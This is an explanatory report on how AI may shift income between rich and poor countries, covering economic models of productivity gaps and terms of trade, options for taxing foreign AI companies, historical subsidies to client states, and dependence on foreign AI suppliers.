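The model can't test Lee's first premise because Filippucci and colleagues hold the share of people in work constant. In the model, if AI lets a bank do the same work with fewer clerks, the displaced clerks find jobs elsewhere at whatever wage employers will pay. That may be a reasonable assumption about a ten-year average in normal times, but it rules out the mass unemployment Lee predicted.

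The model also cannot test the second premise, because it ignores the companies that make AI, including their profits and the prices they charge. Filippucci and colleagues justify this by arguing that competition will probably pass most of the benefit on to users through low prices, unless lasting monopolies emerge. The omission helps explain why Switzerland does so well in the model, where it pays American suppliers nothing for the AI that makes its banks more productive.

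Payments to AI suppliers are small so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and the six leading Chinese developers together sell about $116 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Even if all of this were profit, a country that gained 5% from AI would pay out only a small part of that gain. But sales are growing fast. If they tripled every year, as OpenAI's recently almost did, they would reach nearly 3% of world output within three years. Users would probably pay that much only if AI were worth more to them than it cost, but the suppliers' countries would then receive a large part of the gain.

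Filippucci and colleagues also leave out some changes that could hurt exporters of office work. They mention that multinationals may use AI to bring customer service back home, but don't model it. In their model, a Philippine call centre can lose business to a more efficient foreign one, but its customers can't replace it with software. The model also omits better translation, which could help the call centre.

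The model includes the poorest countries only to account for all world trade, and Filippucci and colleagues don't report results for them. The range of 0.1 to 0.95 points therefore compares the United States with Mexico and excludes countries as poor as Mali.

### The IMF's estimates for poorer countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), includes low-income countries in its estimates. It assumes that AI raises productivity in the United States over ten years by 4.3% in an optimistic scenario and 1.5% in a cautious one. It then scales this gain for other countries according to their exposure to AI and their preparedness, an index that combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

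In local services such as shops, schools and clinics, 67% of American workers and 47% of workers in low-income countries have jobs highly exposed to AI. The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness, and low-income countries score 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so the poorer group gets about a third of the American productivity gain in these services. The effect on total output also depends on investment and trade.

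| Increase in output after ten years | Optimistic scenario | Cautious scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
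| Remaining countries, mostly poor | 2.2% | 0.7% |

China gains less than Europe in this model because more of its people work in factories, where AI has less effect. Cerutti and colleagues note that the model could underestimate China's gains if AI also makes industrial robots much better.

Even in the IMF model's optimistic scenario, the United States pulls ahead of the two poorest groups by only about 3%. That is a third of the gap in the OECD and Harvard model, although the IMF model covers much poorer countries. The gap is smaller mainly because the two teams measure a country's ability to use AI differently. On the IMF's index, the United States scores 0.77 and Mexico 0.53, while Filippucci and colleagues expect adoption in leading countries to be several times higher than in Mexico even after ten years. The 36-to-1 gap in ChatGPT use suggests that the IMF's index overstates how able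 poor countries have been to use AI so far. If so, the IMF's estimates for them are too high, at least for the next few years.

Cerutti and colleagues also considered a case in which poorer countries other than China had trouble getting chips, data and other AI technology, for example because of export restrictions. They assumed that this would halve the productivity gains in those countries. Output in those countries then rose by about one percentage point less on average, and the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries. Output in the United States and other rich countries hardly changed. In this model, an AI-rich state could therefore withhold the technology with little harm to its own economy, but the model doesn't count the sales its AI companies would lose.

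Cerutti and colleagues modeled what would happen if every emerging and low-income country were as prepared for AI as the best-prepared country in its group. The gap narrowed, but much of it remained.

Forecasts of the total gain vary even more than forecasts of the gap between countries. World output rises by nearly 4% over ten years in the IMF's optimistic scenario and by 1.3% in the cautious one. The World Trade Organization expects AI to add 12–13% by 2040, as reported in Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, and warns that the gap could widen.

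The IMF model has no unemployment, and Cerutti and colleagues don't consider whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The model also has no foreign ownership, so no country's profits go to shareholders in another. Like the OECD and Harvard model, it can estimate how unevenly productivity gains would spread, but it can't show whether Lee was right about jobs or profits.

### If AI replaces unskilled workers

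The most pessimistic model also comes from the IMF. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) ask what happens when machines become good substitutes for people. They call all such machines, including software, "robots." Their simplest model has one rich country and one poor one, which make the same product. The rich country is more productive, so its workers earn more. They model the arrival of AI as a doubling of what each robot can produce, in both countries at once.

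The outcome depends on how easily a robot can do a worker's job. Alonso and colleagues measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is 1, then making workers 10% more expensive relative to robots leads firms to use about 10% more robots per worker. If it is 3, they use about 33% more. In the model, this gives a simple rule for comparing the two countries:

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^elasticity

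Suppose that wages are ten times higher in the rich country.

| Elasticity | Robots per worker, rich country relative to poor | Spending on robots per dollar of wages, rich country relative to poor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | The same |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 100 times |

With an elasticity of 1, robots are equally important to both economies, and both grow by the same percentage when robots improve. With an elasticity of 3, the poor country has hardly any robots to improve. It also has little reason to buy more, since replacing a worker on $2 an hour saves much less than replacing one on $20. Both countries end up richer, but the gap between them widens.

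Using data on factory robots from 43 countries, Alonso and colleagues found that 1% higher wages were associated with about 1.65% more robots per worker. Combined with changes over time, this suggests an elasticity between 1.5 and 3. They describe it as a rough estimate, since countries with high wages may use more robots for other reasons, such as having more engineers. The estimate is also based on machines that weld and lift, so it may be a poor guide to software. A chatbot costs much less than a welding robot, so it could be worth using even where wages are low.

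In the model, better robots also make it very profitable to invest in the rich country, so savers in the poor country send their money there instead of investing at home. With an elasticity of 3, the poor country's output falls for a time, and its wages take longer to recover than those in the rich country. In the long run, the poor country's savers earn interest on what they lent, but this doesn't help labourers who have no savings.

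The poor country could prevent most of the temporary fall by stopping money from leaving. But it would then lose nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption, because its people would own no share of the rich country's robots. A poor country would face much the same trade-off in buying shares in foreign AI companies.

The more recent IMF model, by Cerutti and colleagues, gives the opposite result for these flows of money. Rich countries' current accounts improve slightly, which means that they borrow less from the rest of the world or lend more to it. The main reason is that the model includes services that countries don't trade much, such as schooling and health care. AI makes these services cheaper in rich countries, and the dollar falls against poorer countries' currencies after adjusting for prices. American exports become cheaper for foreigners, and the extra exports more than pay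 for the additional investment. This can't happen in the simplest model by Alonso and colleagues, which has only one product.

So far, American companies have paid for much of the AI investment boom out of their own cash flow, which gives little support to the idea that poor countries' savings are paying for American data centres. The boom could still hurt poor countries if it raised interest rates worldwide, even without money visibly leaving them.

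AI does the most damage to poor countries through the terms of trade. In a larger version of the model, Alonso and colleagues add a second product and divide workers into skilled and unskilled. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more productive. The poor country has mostly unskilled workers, so it specialises in products that need a lot of them, and AI drives down the price of those products.

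Suppose a country sells shirts at $10 and buys sewing machines at $500, so it has to sell 50 shirts to pay for one machine. If automation elsewhere pushes the price of a shirt down to $8, it has to sell 62.5. To keep buying as many machines as before, it would have to make 25% more shirts with the same workers, which is difficult if it has few robots. Unlike the country that lost by not adopting AI and falling behind its competitors, this one can lose even if it has access to the same robots as they do, because its wages are too low for the robots to be worth buying.

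In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020), Alonso, Kothari and Rehman explain that this could leave the poor country permanently poorer in absolute terms. They recommend that developing countries urgently improve education and productivity so that robots help their workers instead of replacing them.

### Whose products become cheaper

The effect on the terms of trade could reverse if AI mainly replaces skilled workers. Alonso and colleagues wrote in 2020, when many economists expected machines to replace unskilled workers first. Since then, language models have proved best at office work, and people who sew shirts or pick coffee are among the least exposed to AI.

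In the OECD and Harvard model, prices fall most in finance, IT, telecommunications and professional services. They fall least in fishing, farming, construction and basic manufacturing such as textiles. A country that sells shirts and buys software would then have better terms of trade. If software became 10% cheaper and shirts only 1% cheaper, the income from each shirt would buy 10% more software.

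India is in a worse position than Bangladesh in this respect because the services most exposed to AI make up nearly 30% of its exports, and their prices are likely to fall. India can still gain overall if its firms use AI to produce much more, as the model predicts if adoption is high. Bangladesh exports mostly clothing, so it has less to lose from cheaper office work and more to gain from buying it.

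This advantage could be temporary. Filippucci and colleagues leave out AI that controls robots because they are unsure how soon it will be widely useful. If robots can one day sew as cheaply as a worker in Dhaka, clothing prices will fall in the way Alonso and colleagues described. A country's terms of trade could therefore improve for ten years and then get much worse, even if it keeps selling the same things.

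### Winners and losers in different countries

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) make the case closest to Lee's in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. They argue that AI will tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which are what most developing countries have to sell. They also expect a few "superstar" firms, based in powerful countries, to serve the whole world. A country could then lose export income while paying a foreign monopoly for its software.

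By their test, workers lose from a new technology if employers want less labour than before at the old wage, because wages will then fall. This can happen even when total output rises, as in the translation agency example.

They use a similar argument for natural resources. In their model, the owners of resources receive a fixed share of world output. If AI reduced this share from 20% to 15% by helping factories and power stations waste less, world output would have to grow by a third for the owners to be as well off as before. If output grew by 10%, their income would fall by 17.5% even though the world as a whole was richer.

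AI also uses resources. In 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that data centres need a lot of electricity, but thought AI would probably reduce total energy demand. Since then, companies have built data centres on a scale that makes this much less certain. Exporters of copper or natural gas may benefit from the boom for now, even if AI later reduces demand.

Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect every developing country to lose. They think China may be among the winners, because it no longer depends mainly on cheap labour. They also think poorer countries could create work by adapting AI to their own farms and services. But their argument does show that a country can have access to better technology and still not gain from it. In the models by Filippucci and Cerutti, countries avoid large losses partly because everyone keeps working and no AI company charges a monopoly price.

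The losers may live in a country whose government can't tax the winners, as the call-centre workers in Manila do. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can make the winners compensate the losers across borders, and that even if one existed, governments that care mainly about their own citizens would be reluctant to pay. This makes Lee's prediction of losses abroad more plausible, but it also casts doubt on his prediction that subsidies would follow.

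## Taxing AI profits abroad and paying subsidies to other states

Lee's third premise was that countries without successful AI companies of their own could not tax the profits from AI. That is largely true, but they can tax sales of AI to their own people and firms. The Philippine government, for example, can tax AI bought in the Philippines, but it can't tax the foreign companies that gain when a call centre in Manila closes.

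### Why the seller's profit escapes

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a *permanent establishment* there, such as an office or a factory. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces these treaties to models that the League of Nations produced in 1928. At that time, a company that sold a lot in a country usually needed staff and a warehouse there. An AI company can sell subscriptions to a million Kenyans without an office in Kenya, by selling from San Francisco and running the model in Ireland.

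Even a local office may bring in little tax. Suppose an American AI company sells $1 billion of services a year in a country and has a marketing office there that costs $20 million to run. The parent company owns the models and signs the contracts, and it pays the office its costs plus 10%. The office makes a profit of $2 million, on which a 25% tax raises $500,000. Tax rules generally allow this payment if an independent marketing firm would have charged about the same.

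Companies also move profits on purpose, for example by having a subsidiary in a tax haven own the software and charge the other subsidiaries for using it. Bajpai cites an estimate that multinationals' use of tax havens costs governments $311 billion a year. If rich individuals' hidden money is included, lower-income countries lose $47 billion. That is far less than rich countries lose, but it equals 49% of lower-income countries' public health budgets.

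The haven may now be the United States itself. According to *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, American multinationals have doubled the profit they shift into the United States since its 2017 tax cuts. If AI companies do the same, more of their profits will end up in the United States, as Lee expected.

### Taxes on the sale

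A *value-added tax* (VAT) is a percentage of the price, which the seller collects from the customer. A foreign company can register and pay it without an office in the country. More than 100 countries charge VAT on digital services, according to VATupdate's *Digital services taxes state of play* (2025). A 15% VAT on $1 billion of AI sales raises $150 million if all the customers are consumers. Businesses can usually reclaim the VAT on what they buy, so if they made 60% of the purchases, the tax would raise only $60 million.

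Customers bear most of a VAT because the seller adds it to the price. The AI company loses some sales if the higher price puts people off, but its profit per sale stays the same. VAT therefore raises money from the use of AI without taxing much of the profit.

A *digital services tax* takes a percentage of a large company's local revenue, whether or not the company has an office in the country or makes a profit. In December 2025, 19 countries had one, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. The rate is 2% in Britain, 3% in France and 5% in Austria. France's tax applies only to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and French revenue of at least €25 million, which exempts nearly all French firms. A 3% tax on $1 billion of AI sales would raise $30 million.

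Most of these taxes cover advertising, online marketplaces and social media, so a company that sells chatbot subscriptions may owe nothing. In a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), British campaigners asked their government to extend its tax to AI companies.

American and European officials both seem to assume that companies bear digital services taxes, but EconoFact found little conclusive evidence. The argument for this view is that a social network spends almost nothing to serve one more advertiser. If its price already brings in as much money as possible, it can't make up for a 3% tax by charging more. The economist Jane Gravelle argues instead that companies generally pass sales-based taxes on to their customers.

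AI is more expensive to supply than a social network because every answer uses compute. For a company that sets its own price, a 3% tax on revenue changes the most profitable price as much as a 3.1% rise in the cost of each answer would (1 ÷ 0.97 = 1.031). If that cost is 35 cents per dollar of sales, roughly what Anthropic's gross margin implies, the rise is about one cent per dollar. How much of that increase customers pay depends on how they respond to higher prices. When many firms sell the same open-weight model at close to cost, they have little profit to absorb the tax and must pass on nearly all of it.

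With a *withholding tax*, the customer deducts a percentage from its payment to the foreign supplier and sends it to the tax office. A 10% tax on $1 billion of sales raises $100 million. This works well for customers such as banks and ministries, but badly for individuals such as students paying by credit card. Many tax treaties also forbid it for ordinary services, although in 2021 the UN added an optional clause to its model treaty that allows it for automated digital services. Suppliers often write contracts that make the customer cover the tax. The customer then has to pay about $111 in total for the supplier to keep $100 after a 10% tax.

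### The OECD's two pillars

In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a plan, negotiated through the OECD, to update the old rules. Its first part, *Pillar One*, would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. The customers' countries could tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue.

Suppose the AI company makes a profit of $300 million on its $1 billion of sales in the country. The country can tax a quarter of the $200 million above 10% of revenue, or $50 million. At a tax rate of 25%, it collects $12.5 million, less than half of the $30 million that a 3% digital services tax would raise. It would collect nothing from a loss-making company such as OpenAI. Worldwide, Pillar One would raise an estimated $17–32 billion, and low- and middle-income countries would gain the most, according to VATupdate's *OECD publishes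 multilateral treaty to replace national digital services taxes* (2023).

Pillar One probably cannot go ahead without American support (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In May 2026, Kenneth Kies, a senior US Treasury official, called the plan "dead" (Bloomberg Law, *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says*, 2026). A month earlier, an OECD official had seen more interest among countries in continuing talks on digital taxation (Bloomberg Law, *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says*, 2026).

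The second part, *Pillar Two*, is a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. If a company pays only 5% in some country, that country can charge the missing 10 percentage points as a top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect them, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from both fallbacks, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). American groups still owe top-up taxes to the countries where they book their profits, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*.

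Campaigners disagree about how much damage the exemption does. Tax Justice Network says governments have given up revenue, while Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* says the tax is still advancing. The exemption makes little direct difference to a country that only buys AI. A top-up tax applies to profits booked in the country. In the example, those are the marketing office's $2 million, and a 25% tax on them already exceeds the minimum.

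### American retaliation

The United States has opposed digital services taxes under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. After an investigation that began in 2020, it proposed tariffs of up to 25% on $880 million of goods from Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariff threat on five countries lifted in digital tax dispute*. It later lifted the threat.

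Canada cancelled its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. It has since repealed the law, and Legree (2026) reports in *How much has Canada lost by repealing the Digital Services Tax?* that an opposition MP wants the government to calculate the lost revenue. India has also dropped its *equalisation levy*, a 6% tax on foreign companies' revenue from online advertising there. Business Today's *With the equalisation levy gone, how taxing digital profits has become complicated* (2026) notes that the technology giants' Indian revenues are booming.

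On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He may not have the legal power to do this. In February, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, and TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) cites that ruling in questioning how realistic the threat is. The president can still impose tariffs after a formal investigation of unfair trade practices, and in July Trump announced such an investigation into the European Union's treatment of American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

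Even an uncertain threat of tariffs can deter a small exporting country from imposing the tax. Suppose a country sells $2 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a tariff cut those sales by a tenth, its exporters would lose $200 million in revenue, nearly seven times what the 3% tax raises.

The European Union is a harder target because its market is so large. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* that a plan for the EU's 2028–2034 budget includes such a tax. The US State Department responded that it rejects any digital services tax, and Ireland also opposes it, according to Kitson (2026) in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Ireland could block the tax because new sources of EU revenue need every member's agreement.

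A digital services tax may be most useful as a concession in trade negotiations. Experts interviewed for *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (Moroses, 2026) expected countries to offer to drop their taxes in return for lower American tariffs.

### The UN tax convention and duties on data

African countries, led by Nigeria, have pushed for new tax rules through the United Nations, where they have more votes than in the OECD. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until December 10, 2026, and plan to send a final text to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to Bajpai. The package has a protocol on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. *Positioning the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, by the South African think tank SAIIA, argues that fairer taxing rights could make countries less reliant on debt and outside finance.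 If so, fewer of them would need the subsidies Lee predicted.

Only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiations, but they included the United States, Britain and Japan. The United States has said it will reject the outcome. Members of the convention could still tax American AI companies that sell to their people, unless a treaty with the United States forbids it. Some governments therefore want the convention to require members to renegotiate conflicting treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*.

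More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions think the current draft is too cautious because it relies on existing treaties and on the rules that let companies set prices between their own subsidiaries, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026).

Countries could also charge customs duties on AI services. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeatedly promised not to impose duties on electronic transmissions, but the promise lapsed in March 2026. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that Brazil and Turkey wanted to renew it for two years, while the United States wanted nearly five. WTO members made no decision on it at a meeting in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

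Many governments have already given up this option in other agreements. The US trade negotiator's office (USTR) says in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that dozens of countries have promised the United States not to impose such duties. Another agreement, with 67 participants, includes a similar promise, though WTO members dispute its legal status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

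A duty on AI would also be very hard to collect. If a Kenyan asks an American model a question and a computer in Ireland generates the answer, customs officers would have to decide what the answer is worth, when it entered Kenya and which country it came from. Jose notes that no WTO member has ever charged a duty of this kind. Supporters argue that many developing countries have weak tax systems and find it easier to tax imports. Opponents reply that the duty would raise costs for local businesses and that VAT collects revenue more efficiently. Local buyers would probably bear much of the cost of either tax.

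### Lost taxes and lost wages

The table compares what a country could collect on $1 billion of AI sales.

| Tax | Revenue | Who probably bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% profit tax on the marketing office | $0.5m | AI company |
| Pillar One, if it took effect | $12.5m | AI company |
| 3% digital services tax | $30m | Disputed |
| 10% withholding tax | $100m | Customers, if contracts say so |
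| 15% VAT, with no business customers | $150m | Customers |

The taxes that raise the most money fall mainly on the country's own people. Lee was therefore wrong if he meant that such a country could raise no money from AI, but he was closer to being right about making foreign companies pay.

Suppose AI also eliminates 100,000 jobs in the country that each paid $5,000 a year, and that the government took 20% of those wages in tax. The workers lose $500 million in wages and the government loses $100 million in tax. The VAT covers the government's loss and leaves $50 million, or $500 for each worker, who has lost $4,000 in take-home pay.

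Even this is optimistic, because the workers also paid VAT. If they spent all of their $400 million in take-home pay on taxed goods, the government loses another $52 million. The budget then roughly balances, with no surplus left for the workers.

Even a 100% tax on the AI company's $300 million profit in the country would not replace the workers' take-home pay. Much of the gain from AI goes to the businesses that use it and to their customers. If a local bank earns more because it uses AI, the government can tax the bank without a new treaty or Washington's permission.

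### What an AI-rich state would gain by paying

Lee concluded that the United States or China would fund welfare in other countries in exchange for access to their markets. In the example, this is a bad deal for the United States because replacing the workers' take-home pay would cost $400 million a year, more than the AI company's entire profit in the country. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the US government would collect only $63 million from that profit. The deal would make more financial sense if AI companies earned far more for each job lost.

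The United States also has a cheaper way to get access. Jose cites an analysis of its recent deals with nine trading partners, which found that it won digital trade commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, without offering to open its own market in return. A country that could easily switch to Chinese AI might get a better offer, but so far China has mostly lent money abroad instead of giving it away. In *Banking on the Belt and Road* (2021), the American research group AidData counted 31 dollars of Chinese loans for every dollar of grants.

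Governments pay other countries for political reasons. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rises by 59% while it has a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Fear of migration can also lead governments to pay. In 2016, the European Union promised €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey, under a deal in which Turkey took back migrants who had crossed to Greece. If AI caused mass unemployment in North Africa, European governments might well pay to keep people from leaving, even though the AI came from the United States.

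### How much client states have received

The closest precedents for Lee's bargain are countries that received large subsidies in return for military or political loyalty.

| Recipient | Payer | Amount a year | Per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, late 1980s | Soviet Union | About $4 billion | About $400 |
| Micronesia, Marshall Islands and Palau | United States | About $325 million | About $2,000 |
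| Egypt (military aid) | United States | $1.3 billion | About $12 |

The Soviet Union supported Cuba largely through trade, by paying far more than the world price for its sugar and selling it cheap oil. This subsidy came to about $400 per person, or roughly $1,100 in today's money. Cuba sent tens of thousands of soldiers to fight in Angola and let the Soviet Union run a listening station near Havana. When Soviet support ended, Cuba's economy shrank by about a third in four years.

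The three Pacific states have agreements called Compacts of Free Association with the United States. In 2024, Congress approved about $6.5 billion for them over 20 years. In return, the United States can keep other countries' armed forces out of a large part of the Pacific and test missiles in the Marshall Islands. The compacts also let the islanders live and work in the United States without a visa, which may be worth more to many of them than the money.

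These cases show that subsidised dependence is possible, but they also suggest that it is affordable mainly when the client is small. The three Pacific states together have fewer than 200,000 people. Paying $2,000 to each of the Philippines' more than 110 million people would cost over $220 billion a year, more than the $212 billion in aid that the OECD's main donor countries gave worldwide in 2024.

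Aid has also been shrinking. It fell 7.1% in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and the OECD projected a further fall of 9–17% in 2025. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain is cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence. Governments made these cuts before AI had caused mass unemployment at home. If it does, their own laid-off workers will compete with foreign ones for the money.

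The best historical evidence for Lee's view is probably the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, or nearly 5% of one year's American output. A programme of the same relative size would now cost more than $300 billion a year, so a rich country can afford large transfers if it sees a strong enough reason. But the Marshall Plan was a temporary effort to rebuild industrial economies and keep them out of the Soviet camp, while Lee's subsidies would have to continue for as long as people had no work.

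An AI-rich state could subsidize friendly governments more cheaply by selling them AI below cost, as the Soviet Union did with oil. This could improve their schools and clinics at little expense to the supplier, but it would not give people money for rent and other living expenses.

### Proposals to share the income

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit by contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become very large compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

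At today's world output, the first threshold is about $116 billion a year. A company with a profit of $1.16 trillion, or 1% of world output, would owe about $10 billion. If its profit doubled, it would owe about $240 billion, more than the entire aid budget of 2024. Making the promise now costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay.

The main objection is that the company might not keep its promise. By the time it owed hundreds of billions of dollars, it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and its shareholders and home government would want the money. It could also reduce its reported profit by spending more on data centres or moving income to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a binding contract, signed while the profits are still unlikely, would be easier to enforce than a vague pledge. A contract would still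 bind only the companies that sign it.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills, data and computing power. Governments could finance such a fund with a small levy on AI, much as France and several other countries already tax airline tickets to help buy medicines for poorer countries. The main objection is that the fund is too small, at less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. It might help countries use AI, but it isn't meant to support people who have lost their jobs.

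Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs its models, which they could use, sell or donate. A person in a poor country could then receive some income from AI without waiting for a foreign government to approve aid. But the share would lose value as computing became cheaper, and the recipient would depend on the company to keep providing it.

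## When reliance on foreign AI becomes dependence

Nearly every country now relies on foreign AI, though so far without the subsidies Lee predicted. Reliance alone gives a supplier little power. If Ecuador stopped selling bananas to Britain, for example, supermarkets would buy them from Colombia. Here, a country counts as dependent only if it couldn't replace the foreign AI quickly and the supplier would lose little by withholding it.

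### What gives a supplier power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can create dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while less than 2% of Germany's trade was with Bulgaria. Germany often paid more than the world price for Bulgarian goods, which benefited Bulgarian farmers. But the more Bulgaria gained from the trade, the more it would lose if Germany ended it. Because both governments knew Germany could stop the trade, it could influence Bulgaria without doing so. The same may be true of AI suppliers, so the rarity of cut-offs doesn't prove that they have little influence.

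By Hirschman's logic, a country that gains 5% of its income from AI also has 5% of its income to lose.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called a country *sensitive* to a cut-off if it suffers before it can react, and *vulnerable* if it keeps suffering after it has done what it can. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil. A sudden price rise hurts both, but if one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost, only the other is vulnerable.

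Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Banks, for example, send many of their international payment instructions through SWIFT, a company in Belgium. In 2012, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. A government with legal power over a hub like SWIFT can cut off countries it hardly trades with, or spy on what passes through the hub. AI has hubs too, including TSMC, ASML and the American cloud companies.

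These ideas suggest three questions about any buyer of AI. How much would the buyer lose if supply stopped? How soon could it find a replacement, and how good would the replacement be? How much would the supplier lose?

### Renting a model from abroad

Suppose a company in Nairobi uses an American model to answer customers' messages for local shops. It pays $5,000 a month and would lose $2,000 a day without the model. A cut-off would cost it $120,000 if it needed 60 days to rebuild its software around another model, but $4,000 if it could switch in two days. The supplier would lose only $60,000 a year, about a millionth of Anthropic's annual sales, though it might worry about alarming its other customers.

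The Kenyan company's position therefore depends mostly on how fast it can switch models. Connecting to a different model may take an afternoon, but checking that it writes good Swahili and doesn't invent refund policies takes longer.

A ban on the whole country would be harder to escape. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving Kenya, neither a second American supplier nor an open-weight model running on an American cloud would work as a backup. Every Kenyan company that relied on American AI would also be looking for a replacement at the same time.

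In a partial precedent, OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu competed to take over the customers. Kenyan companies can now use models from the same Chinese firms. As long as they can, and the company in Nairobi keeps its software easy to adapt, it relies on American AI without depending on it.

### When Microsoft cut off an Indian oil company

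One of the best-documented service cut-offs of recent years involved ordinary office software. The Indian company Nayara Energy owns a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025), a publication on trade controls. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara.

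Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to India's Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also complained that Microsoft was restricting its access to its own data, even though it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara* (2025).

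Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court notified it of the case, before the hearing. The court told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns Nayara raised, according to Rediff (2025).

Nayara's refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara could replace its email within days, but not the data it had stored with Microsoft. It also had an advantage that a company in a small country might lack, because Microsoft has a large business in India and a fight with an Indian court could have cost Microsoft far more than Nayara's fees.

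Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. The pressure came from Europe, which has none of the largest cloud companies but can penalise American ones that operate there. A customer therefore has to consider every government its supplier obeys. Suppliers can also cut off services on their own initiative. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

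### Running a Chinese model on a government's own servers

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it and keep it forever, so it loses nothing immediately if the developer stops publishing new models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that such a government's dependence comes from "the next release they don't have".

The loss grows as the model ages. If a new open model comes out every six months, and each is three months behind the leading closed model at release, the government's model will be between three and nine months behind, or six on average. With yearly releases, the average rises to nine months. If releases stop, the government falls another month behind every month. A tax office that uses AI to sort letters may hardly notice, but a cybersecurity agency could soon face attackers with much better AI than its own.

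Sharma considers this kind of dependence shallow today, because adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes only days and a ministry could still redo its training on an American model. But governments could accumulate customised Chinese models, along with software tools and engineers suited to them, until switching becomes too expensive. The United States had this problem with Chinese telecoms equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural networks, the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is unfinished.

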